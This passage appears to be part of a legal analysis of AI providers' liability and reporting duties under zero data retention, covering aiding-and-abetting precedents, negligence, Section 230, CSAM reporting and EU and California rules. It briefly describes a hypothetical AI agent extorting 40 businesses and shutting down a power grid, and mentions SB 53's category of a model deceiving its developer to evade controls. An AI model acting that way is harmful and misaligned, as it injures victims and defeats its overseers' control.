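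Hamilton's bookkeeping would have been innocent if she had done it for an honest antiques dealer. *Halberstam* therefore seems to expose anyone who sells ordinary services to liability, and for about forty years plaintiffs tried to use it against such sellers.

### ISIS on social media

In 2017 a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a federal antiterrorism law that names *Halberstam* as the framework for claims of aiding terrorism. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, that the companies knew this, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS material to people likely to be interested in it.

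The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It reduced *Halberstam* to a basic idea, "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and found none here. ISIS opened accounts the same way as everyone else, and the algorithms handled its posts like any others. The companies' main fault was failing to remove ISIS, and the law rarely treats inaction as help without an independent duty to act. The family also hadn't alleged that ISIS used the platforms to plan the Reina attack, so on their theory the companies would have aided every ISIS attack in the world.

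The Court said that strong proof that the help was substantial can make up for weaker proof of knowledge, and vice versa. It also said that less proof of blame is needed when the help is closely connected to the particular attack than when the connection is remote.

A Lawfare commentary argues that the Court effectively rewrote the statute, since Congress had chosen *Halberstam* and the Court created a new standard. Mentzer (2025) complains that courts cite similar precedents for meaningfully different tests of the helper's state of mind, and proposes a sliding scale to resolve the inconsistency. A provider's lawyer still can't be sure exactly how much a company has to know to be liable.

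### Guns, morphine and bribes

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers in 2021. It alleged that the companies supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers, failed to control those dealers, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels. One Colt pistol carried the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. A federal law bars most suits against gun makers over criminals' misuse of guns, so Mexico needed to show that the companies had themselves broken the law by aiding illegal sales.

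In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by dealers. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) show how the Court applied *Taamneh*. Aiding normally has to be tied to specific wrongs, and Mexico hadn't identified a single illegal sale or named the rogue dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think the manufacturers knew what individual dealers did. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers broke the law and could have done more to find them, but it called this indifference rather than aiding.

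The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court had upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

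AI companies also offer volume discounts and employ salespeople, so those facts alone aren't enough to tell a guilty provider from an innocent one. The quantity of morphine was incriminating because a doctor has few lawful uses for that much, whereas an AI customer that sends 300 times as many requests as another may just have a popular app.

*Atchley* shows what kind of claim can still go forward after *Taamneh*. Americans injured in Iraq, and the families of those killed, sued drug and medical equipment companies. They alleged that the companies had paid bribes, typically 20% of the contract price, to a militia that controlled Iraq's health ministry and that some US officials called "The Pill Army." The companies also allegedly supplied free medicine off the books, which the militia could sell or give to its fighters. In January 2026 the court let the claims proceed because the allegations,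 which it had to assume were true, described unusual and unlawful business dealings that helped fund a definable set of attacks. But Pillard also wrote that a helper must know that the help will be used for further terrorist acts or will make them materially more likely, not just that it goes to a terrorist organization.

### Cox and the pirate who tells the salesman

The internet provider Cox had something close to a list of culprits, which neither the social media companies nor the gun makers had received. Record companies had sent Cox notices that each identified a connection someone had used to pirate music. A jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion.

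In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 25, 2026), seven Supreme Court justices held that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough to make a provider contributorily liable for copyright infringement. The provider must intend its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it, and Cox had done neither. A service isn't tailored to infringement if it has substantial lawful uses, like the Betamax video recorder, whose maker the Court protected from liability in 1984.

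Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule went much too far. She pointed out that it would protect a company that sells an internet connection to a man who says in the store that his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding liability and allowed courts to infer intent from sufficiently certain knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody.

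Under her approach, Cox still lacked the required knowledge, because each notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it. The pirate might be a teenager in the house or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. She thought Cox knew even less when its customer was a smaller internet company with thousands of users of its own. An AI provider could make the same argument if its customer is a reseller or an app with thousands of end users, but the argument fails if the customer itself is the criminal.

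*Cox* is a copyright decision. In *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, the law firm Knobbe Martens says it could affect generative AI services. Those effects are easiest to see when users produce copies of protected work. A victim of fraud or extortion would rely on different law. Still, a judge who is unsure how to treat an AI provider will find three recent Supreme Court decisions that favor the seller.

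### An extortion scheme run by an agent

Suppose a company that claims to make accounting software passes a provider's checks, gets zero data retention (ZDR), and builds an AI agent on the provider's model. Over 13 weeks, the agent breaks into 40 small businesses, copies their files, works out from their financial records what each can afford, and writes each a separate ransom note. The provider's classifiers block some requests but miss most. At the end of week six, a victim's lawyer sends the provider a letter with the ransom note and the customer's name and account number. A manager believes the letter but leaves the account open.

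Extortion is plainly a wrong that causes injury, so the first element is easy. The provider has no general awareness of a role in it until the letter arrives, and almost certainly does afterward. The six factors then look like this:

| Factor | Hamilton | The provider before the letter | The provider after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | A burglar with a houseful of loot needs someone to handle the sales | Extortion needs a break-in and a threat, and the model helps with both | The same |
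| Amount of help | Years of books and letters | Large: the model contributes at nearly every step | Large |
| Presence | Absent | The model was running during each attack, but no employee was watching | The same |
| Relationship | Lived with the burglar and shared the money | Arm's-length seller with thousands of customers | The same, unless staff gave special help |
| State of mind | Knew that she was helping with some kind of theft | Unaware of this customer's crimes | Knew |
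| Duration | About five years | Six weeks | Seven weeks |

Before the letter, the aiding claim should fail. The provider helped substantially but didn't know it was helping an extortionist, and even a generous sliding scale requires some knowledge as well as some help. After the letter, the claim is plausible but not certain to succeed. In *Smith & Wesson* the Court wrote that it was "far from clear" that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding. If the agent attacked 18 businesses before the letter and 22 after it, probably only the 22 would have much of a claim.

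The model gives the extortionist the same help whether or not the provider keeps the text. ZDR mainly affects what the provider can find out and what the victims can later prove. But the victims might argue that ZDR was special treatment, since the provider approves it for each customer. Twitter, by contrast, gave ISIS nothing that other users didn't get. This argument seems weak when thousands of honest businesses have the same setting. It would be much stronger if a salesman had recommended ZDR to this customer as a way to avoid attention.

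The businesses would probably sue under state law, because federal courts don't assume that a federal statute allows civil aiding claims unless it provides for them. Many states follow the rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that a person is liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so state courts may or may not follow its reasoning. English civil law is harder on victims because it generally requires the helper to have shared a common plan with the wrongdoer, and knowingly making the wrong easier isn't enough.

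### Telephone company or ghostwriter?

Much of the disagreement about AI providers is over which older business they resemble. In *Taamneh* the Court observed that people wouldn't normally describe a phone company as aiding a drug deal that its customers arranged by phone, even if its conference calls made the deal easier. An AI provider can point out that it also sells a general service on standard terms, that nearly all of its customers are honest, that it forbids extortion and tries to block it, and that its employees never see the request. It can also argue that if general availability protected Twitter, whose algorithms recommended ISIS posts, it should protect a company whose software only answers the requests it receives.

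But a telephone carries the caller's own words, and the extortionist in the hypothetical may not have written any of his threats. The model read 40 sets of accounts and produced 40 threats, each tailored to its victim. We wouldn't compare a human consultant who did that to a phone company. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a lawsuit that describes AI help in similar terms, alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband and get away with it. On this view, answering a request is an act, so the provider can't claim that it merely stood by. A model also differs from the recommendation algorithms in *Taamneh*, which sorted posts that ISIS had written, because it composes something new.

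The ghostwriter comparison answers the argument about inaction well, and it also makes the help look more substantial and more closely tied to the particular crime. But it doesn't show that the provider knew about the crime. The human consultant would be guilty because he understood what he was writing and for whom. When software writes the threat, nobody at the provider may have known about it, and companies ordinarily know things through people. So the comparison probably can't support an aiding claim by itself. It matters most once somebody at the provider has read the lawyer's letter, because the company's product then writes every new threat for a customer the company knows is an extortionist.

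The telephone comparison isn't always safe for providers either. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), California prosecuted the owner of a telephone answering service who knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The appeals court cleared him of conspiracy because he charged them no more than anyone else, his service had many lawful uses, and prostitutes didn't make up an unusual share of his business. But the court added that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes, for example if an answering service knowingly kept serving people who were extorting a ransom. This was a comment by one state court almost sixty years ago, and the recent Supreme Court cases point the other way. Still, it suggests that whether a judge accepts the telephone comparison may depend on what the customer was doing.

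### Negligence

A victim can win a negligence claim without proving that the provider was an accomplice, by showing that it owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A provider's near certainty that some of its 10,000 ZDR customers are misusers is often what matters in negligence, though it is almost useless for proving willful blindness or aiding, because a company can take reasonable precautions against a risk without knowing which customer will cause the harm.

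A victim who sues an AI provider must first show that it owed a duty of care, which is difficult because American law doesn't usually make people protect strangers from criminals. The exception is when they have a special relationship with one or the other, as a therapist has with a dangerous patient in some states. OpenAI relies on this rule in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Plaintiffs can reply that the rule covers failures to rescue, and that a company whose product made the attack easier helped create the danger. Courts generally expect people to take care that their activities don't create unreasonable risks, including the risk that someone will misuse what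 they supply.

Judges sometimes use another of Learned Hand's formulas, from 1947, to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the ten misusers among the 10,000 ZDR customers each cause $1 million of harm a year, and cross-request detection would stop half of it. The precaution would prevent $5 million of harm, so if it costs the provider $2 million, a reasonable provider would adopt it. But if it also costs each customer $500 in storage fees and legal work, the total rises to $7 million, and under the formula the provider isn't careless for skipping it. Real juries don't calculate like this, and nobody has reliable figures to give them. The example still shows why privacy matters here, since lost privacy counts as a cost of the precaution. That cost can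 justify plain ZDR for a hospital, but it does little to justify it for a customer with nothing confidential to protect.

A provider has a stronger defense if its competitors sell the same service, but that defense can still fail. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tug companies didn't supply them. Providers may likewise come to be expected to use systems such as PSP and EFS, even if most don't. Before these systems existed, a provider could truthfully say that it had to either keep customers' text or give up looking across requests, but that claim is now harder to make.

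Causation is easier for the provider to contest. If the extortionist would have switched to another company's model within a day, closing his account might have saved nobody. The provider may also argue that the criminal's own decision was the real cause, though this often fails when the risk of that kind of crime was the reason the provider had to take care. Victims of a ZDR customer may struggle to prove what the model wrote unless police find a copy on the customer's computer. Most states also limit negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, so the 40 businesses might recover nothing in negligence for the ransoms they paid. A person physically injured in an attack would not face that limit.

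A court considered whether an AI company had taken enough care in *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025). Walters, a Georgia radio host, sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters hadn't shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. She rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes was careless in itself, because a company would then be liable however careful it had been. The ruling comes from one state trial judge and concerns a false statement that the journalist didn't believe. But under her reasoning, precautions count in a company's favor, and a provider that ran no checks on its ZDR customers couldn't use that defense.

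### Is a model a defective product?

Product liability depends on the product sold, not on what the seller knew about a particular buyer. In many states, a design is defective if it creates foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The victims of the extortion scheme might propose alternatives such as better refusals, limits on what an agent can do unsupervised, or detection that works with ZDR. They would have to show that the alternative was practical and would have prevented their losses.

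Plaintiffs would first have to persuade the court that access to a model is a product, since the law on products developed around physical goods and courts have often treated software as a service and text as ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Federal judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead, treating the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also refused to dismiss a claim that Google had aided the chatbot company. The mother alleged that Google knew of the dangers and supplied the company with computing services. The decision suggests that infrastructure suppliers are not always safe from such claims. But the ruling rested on her allegations, and the parties agreed to settle in January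 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed it.

More courts will soon have to decide this question. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. Many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over its social media products. The allegations in these suits are unproven, and they are a poor guide to ZDR because a consumer chatbot company deals directly with the person who is harmed or does the harm, while a ZDR provider may have a customer and a reseller between it and that person.

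A new European Union directive extends product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and injured people won't have to prove fault. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and some lost data, so the 40 businesses couldn't use it. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It is less clear what should happen when the provider never kept the text.

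### Does Section 230 protect what a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a website over what its users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It doesn't apply to intellectual property claims or federal criminal law, so it wouldn't have helped Cox and wouldn't stop a prosecution under section 2. But it could defeat a state-law claim for aiding or negligence.

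Whether Section 230 protects an AI provider from liability for its model's output depends on who provided the information. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as having provided it. If an extortionist writes a threat and the model corrects the spelling, the threat is still mostly his, and the AI provider has a reasonable claim to protection. If he asks for a letter that will frighten a dentist and the model writes all of it, the AI provider looks at least partly responsible for creating it. Many real requests fall between these two, and it isn't obvious where a court would draw the line. Under zero data retention, there may be no record of which kind of request it was.

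The Supreme Court could have clarified Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which it decided on the same day as *Taamneh*. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, the Court decided the case on the aiding question and avoided Section 230. *Gonzalez* was about recommendations, but Justice Gorsuch suggested at oral argument, in a remark that isn't binding, that Section 230 wouldn't protect content that AI generates itself. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. It argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, and she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech.

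The two defenses are hard to combine. Attributing a model's answer to the customer brings a provider closer to Section 230, which covers information provided by somebody else, but it weakens the provider's claim that the answer is its own protected expression. The Florida State case may test the First Amendment defense. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the plaintiff has told the court that OpenAI can't rely on it.

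## What must a provider look for, report, keep and delete?

US federal law requires AI providers to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they know about, but not to search for it. No general American law requires them to look for customers' fraud, hacking or weapons work, or to keep prompts in case they are needed later. European law limits how long companies may keep personal data and will soon require logs for some AI systems. Zero data retention (ZDR) makes it easy to comply with a duty to delete, but it can leave a provider with little to put in a report.

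### Reporting CSAM

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation of the main federal laws on CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the federal government, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police. Providers may also report a violation that someone seems to be planning, but they don't have to. The section doesn't require them to monitor users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations.

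The U.S. Code's *Definitions* apply this duty to electronic communication services and remote computing services, without mentioning AI. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public, which describes a model API fairly well. The large AI companies file reports anyway, so courts may not have to decide soon whether the duty covers them. Most of the duty concerns images and video. A text-only request usually triggers it only if it reveals child sex trafficking or an attempt to entice a child.

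The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, added trafficking and enticement to the offenses providers must report in May 2024. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Later failures can bring fines of up to $1 million.

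The act also requires a provider that files a report to keep the report's contents for one year, up from 90 days, and allows it to keep them longer to help fight child exploitation. The provider must also keep any "reasonably accessible" files that give context, and limit which employees can open them. Under ZDR, the earlier prompts in a conversation are usually gone by the time the provider files a report, and the law doesn't penalize it for not having stored them.

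### Why flagged images are an exception to ZDR

OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible CSAM, even under ZDR, so that a person can review it. A provider that scans would struggle to comply with Section 2258A without this exception, though the section doesn't explicitly require it.

Suppose, for example, that one uploaded image in a million is CSAM, and a classifier catches nine in ten of those but wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. Out of ten million images, it would flag nine that are CSAM and about 1,000 that aren't, such as family photos of children in the bath. Such a flag falls well short of actual knowledge. If the provider deleted every image after processing, it couldn't review the flagged ones later, so it would have to report everyone flagged, including about 1,000 innocent people, or nobody. If it did file a report, it would have nothing to preserve.

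Matching against known images is much more reliable. The software computes a hash, a short code that identifies a file, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have identified as CSAM. Even so, the messaging app Kik has an employee look at each match before reporting it. In *United States v. Guard* (2025), the Second Circuit wrote that Kik has actual knowledge once the software has found a match and the employee has reviewed the file.

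A provider might try to escape the duty by scanning images and deleting the flagged ones before anyone could look at them. That would be close to willful blindness. It is less certain whether willful blindness can satisfy a law that specifies "actual knowledge", particularly when the same law doesn't require scanning.

OpenAI requires ZDR customers to comply with any moderation and reporting laws, but it still has its own duty to report. Section 2258A places that duty on whichever company has the knowledge, and a contract can't transfer it. If an image reaches OpenAI's reviewers and they recognize it as CSAM, OpenAI has to report it even if the customer has promised to.

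### Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 15,079 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026:

| Reason for the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 |
| Total that Anthropic gives | 15,079 |

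The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. The figures also don't separate ZDR customers from others. Anthropic says its scanning covers its first-party services, so the figures may leave out anything that cloud companies selling Claude find themselves.

About 84% of the reports came from matches with known images. A provider can find those by checking one file at a time, without storing anything about the user, so ZDR probably interferes less with detecting CSAM than with detecting almost any other kind of misuse. ZDR matters more for the 193 reports in the third category, because grooming often becomes apparent only over a long conversation, and a provider that deletes each exchange is more likely to miss it.

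ZDR can also make a report less useful to the police. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that providers include in a report the suspect's account details, the prompt, the file, and the order of events, such as repeated attempts. It also recommends one report per user or incident instead of one per file, so investigators can see related activity together. Under ZDR, OpenAI could supply the flagged image and the account name, but probably not the earlier prompts. The customer might have those prompts, along with the end user's name.

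### Why Congress left searching voluntary

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private papers, and courts have extended this to email. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies acting on their own initiative. If Congress ordered providers to scan everything, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless government search and ask judges to exclude the evidence.

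In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC had carried out a search covered by the Fourth Amendment when it opened an email forwarded by AOL. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email with known CSAM, so AOL stopped the email and sent it to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and viewed all four images, going further than AOL had. Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that NCMEC counted as part of the government because Congress had given it police functions that no private group has. Ackerman still lost, because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

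The ruling was about NCMEC's search, not AOL's scan. But Gorsuch also discussed *Skinner* (1989), in which federal rules required railroads to test some workers for drugs and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged them. Mandatory scanning for CSAM would look a lot like the required tests. It could still be constitutional, since the Court upheld the railroad tests as a reasonable safety measure, but that reasoning is harder to apply when the main purpose is to collect evidence for prosecutors.

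Voluntary scanning has so far held up in court. In *Guard*, the Second Circuit agreed that NCMEC is a governmental entity, but found no proof that Kik had acted for it. Kik's software used NCMEC's list of hashes, but the court wanted evidence of more involvement than that. It limited its ruling to the facts of the case, so a defendant with stronger evidence of how NCMEC and a company worked together might succeed.

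Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a reported file that no employee of the provider has viewed. Two federal appeals courts let police open it without one if it exactly matches a file an employee has already viewed, while three require a warrant. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google's software had sent 19 reports about a man's files without any employee looking at them, and a detective opened a few of the files before seeking a warrant. The D.C. Circuit left the disagreement unresolved and upheld the conviction because a magistrate judge had later told the detective he could open the files.

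If a provider's employee has already looked at the flagged file, the police generally don't need a warrant to look at the same thing. This is another practical reason to keep the image for manual review, especially when a classifier flags an image nobody has seen before.

### The EU's ban on general monitoring duties

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, bars governments from imposing a general duty on "intermediary services" to monitor what they carry or store, or to actively look for illegal activity. Companies may still look voluntarily. But a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police or courts.

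A model API probably falls outside both rules. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. A model generates a new answer, and a provider that logs the exchange for abuse monitoring does so for its own purposes. Uploaded files and saved conversations are closer to hosting, but ZDR generally excludes those features, so a plain request under ZDR has very little in common with hosting. Anthropic publishes reports under the act only for "certain features of Claude.ai", which suggests that it thinks the act doesn't cover its API.

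If that is right, API providers don't have the reporting duty, but they also can't rely on the ban if a European government tries to make them monitor. Other laws, including EU privacy protections, would still limit what a government could demand.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also contains a duty to report CSAM to the National Crime Agency. The duty applies to search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content, so it would be more likely to cover some customers' apps than the API behind them.

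### How long may a provider keep personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and UK law let companies keep data about identifiable people only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so a provider has to be able to justify the period it chooses. Thirty days for abuse monitoring is fairly easy to defend if investigations often take that long. Keeping flagged content for two years, as Anthropic may, needs a better reason, especially when a reviewer has found that the content was flagged by mistake.

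Under the GDPR, when a business sends its clients' data to an AI provider, the provider normally acts on the business's instructions and must delete or return the data when the service ends. If the provider also keeps the data to enforce its own rules, it may become legally responsible for that use and need its own justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing crime. ZDR avoids most of this issue. The GDPR doesn't require ZDR, but still applies for the seconds the model takes to process the text.

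American and European duties can conflict. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping data only if it comes from EU or member state law. A provider that preserves a European user's image for a year after a CyberTipline report therefore needs another justification. It could probably rely on its legitimate interest in obeying American law and helping to catch abusers. The order to preserve ChatGPT logs for the New York Times case raised the same problem for much more innocent material.

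### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, to record events automatically. The seller and the organization that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law or another rule provides otherwise. The seller must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

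These duties were to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duties mostly fall on customers. If a company builds a hiring tool on a provider's model and sells it under its own name, the company has to make sure the tool keeps logs. It can still use ZDR, because the act doesn't say the model's provider must hold them. But then it can't rely on the provider's records to reconstruct why the tool rejected an applicant. The act requires logs of events that help identify risks, which doesn't necessarily mean every prompt. A log could record the time, the model version, the result and whether a person overruled it. A discrimination complaint about a hiring tool would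 be hard to investigate, though, without the text the model read.

### What incident rules assume a provider can see

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

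Suppose a ZDR customer's AI agent shuts down part of a power grid. The provider reads about the outage on Monday, and on Thursday the grid operator tells it that its model was involved. The provider's two days to report start on Thursday, because the deadline depends on when it becomes aware of its model's role. The report should cover the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. The provider can give the account name, the times and perhaps some classifier results, but the customer may be the only one who knows what the agent was told to do. If the customer uses OpenAI's Private Safety Processing or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it may have stored the relevant exchanges and could share them. Otherwise the provider may never be able to explain what happened.

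The Code partly addresses this. Under it, signatories should look for incidents in police and news reports, social media and research, and make it easy for customers and others to report them. That should work for a blackout, which everyone notices, but it works less well for a theft of medical records in which the victims never learn that the thief used AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

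The law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, a death or injury after the developer loses control of one, and catastrophic harm, such as a weapons attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. People outside the company would probably notice these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Often only the developer could discover this, and only if it checks what its models do. A company that keeps records could still miss such an incident if, like Anthropic, it checks only a small share of some internal traffic.

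Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a provider to store customers' prompts. Under both, a provider's duty to report depends on what it finds out, so a provider that learns less will usually have less to report.

### Threats of violence

No US federal law appears to require an AI provider to tell the police when a user threatens to hurt someone. But federal law does let communication and computing services disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

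Canada has come closest to changing this. In February 2026 a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, but it told the police only after the attack. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. The province's attorney general then asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that fall, but it wasn't clear whether he meant a new law or an existing bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

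The existing bill, C-34, dates from June 10 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. A protocol could range from displaying a hotline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effectiveness depends on how such details are worked out (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*).

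The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. Gluck and Fryc, who compile it, note that rules on responding to harm can include emergency reports to law enforcement. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require operators of companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions", which a state Assembly analysis defines as statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others.

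California's SB 243, passed in 2025, already requires chatbot platforms to have protocols to detect and respond to signs of suicide and self-harm, according to another California Assembly analysis. A real-time classifier can do much of this without storing the conversation. The duty falls on the company that operates the chatbot, which is often the AI provider's customer and can read its own users' messages.

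Tumbler Ridge is a good argument for a duty to report, but a poor one for banning ZDR. OpenAI had already found the account and judged it dangerous enough to ban, but no rule required it to call the police. A reporting duty would be harder to apply to a ZDR customer's app. The provider's classifier might catch a threat, but the provider may not know who typed it and would have no earlier messages to show whether the person was planning an attack or writing a novel. Lawmakers could require the provider to alert the customer immediately, and require the customer, which can usually identify the user, to decide whether to call the police. This wouldn't work if the customer also kept no records, or if the customer made the threat.

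The table compares the main duties now in force or scheduled.

| Rule | Look for | Report | Keep | Delete | Effect of ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on CSAM | Nothing | CSAM, child trafficking and enticement, once known | Contents of the report, for one year | No duty | Leaves less context for a report; flagged images are an exception |
| EU Digital Services Act (probably not plain API use) | No general duty | Suspected threats to life or safety, for hosting services | No general duty to keep prompts | Illegal material, once known, to keep protection from liability | Makes it less likely that the act applies |
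| GDPR and UK equivalent | Nothing | Breaches of personal data | Only what a stated purpose requires | Personal data no longer needed | **Satisfies the duty to delete, but removes evidence that other duties may call for** |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Problems with the system after sale | Serious incidents | Logs, for at least six months | As the GDPR requires | **Helps with deletion, but the customer must keep its own logs** |
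| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most powerful models | Serious incidents | First report in 2 to 15 days | Incident records, for five years under the Code | As the GDPR requires | **Helps with deletion, but makes incidents harder to find and explain** |
| California SB 53 | No duty to monitor customers | Critical safety incidents, in 15 days or 24 hours | No duty to keep prompts | No duty | Makes incidents in customers' traffic harder to discover |
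| California SB 243 | Signs of suicide or self-harm | No duty to call the police | No duty to keep prompts | No duty | Little, if the chatbot's operator checks messages in real time |

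## Does looking expose a provider to more liability?

Looking for misuse can increase a provider's liability if the law holds it liable only for harm it knew about. If an employee reads an alert and misjudges it, victims can use that alert as evidence, which wouldn't exist if the provider had never looked. American courts faced this problem in 1990s cases about online services. Lawmakers solved part of it, but their solutions don't suit AI providers well. In dozens of lawsuits over a 2026 school shooting in Canada, some of the most damaging allegations concern what OpenAI found when it looked for misuse.

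### CompuServe and Prodigy

In 1990 the online service CompuServe carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. An outside company wrote and uploaded it, and CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before its subscribers did. A rival publisher sued over several remarks, including one that called the rival's product a "start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the service to a library or bookstore, which can't check everything on its shelves. The judge held that CompuServe would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the remarks, and ruled in its favor because it did not.

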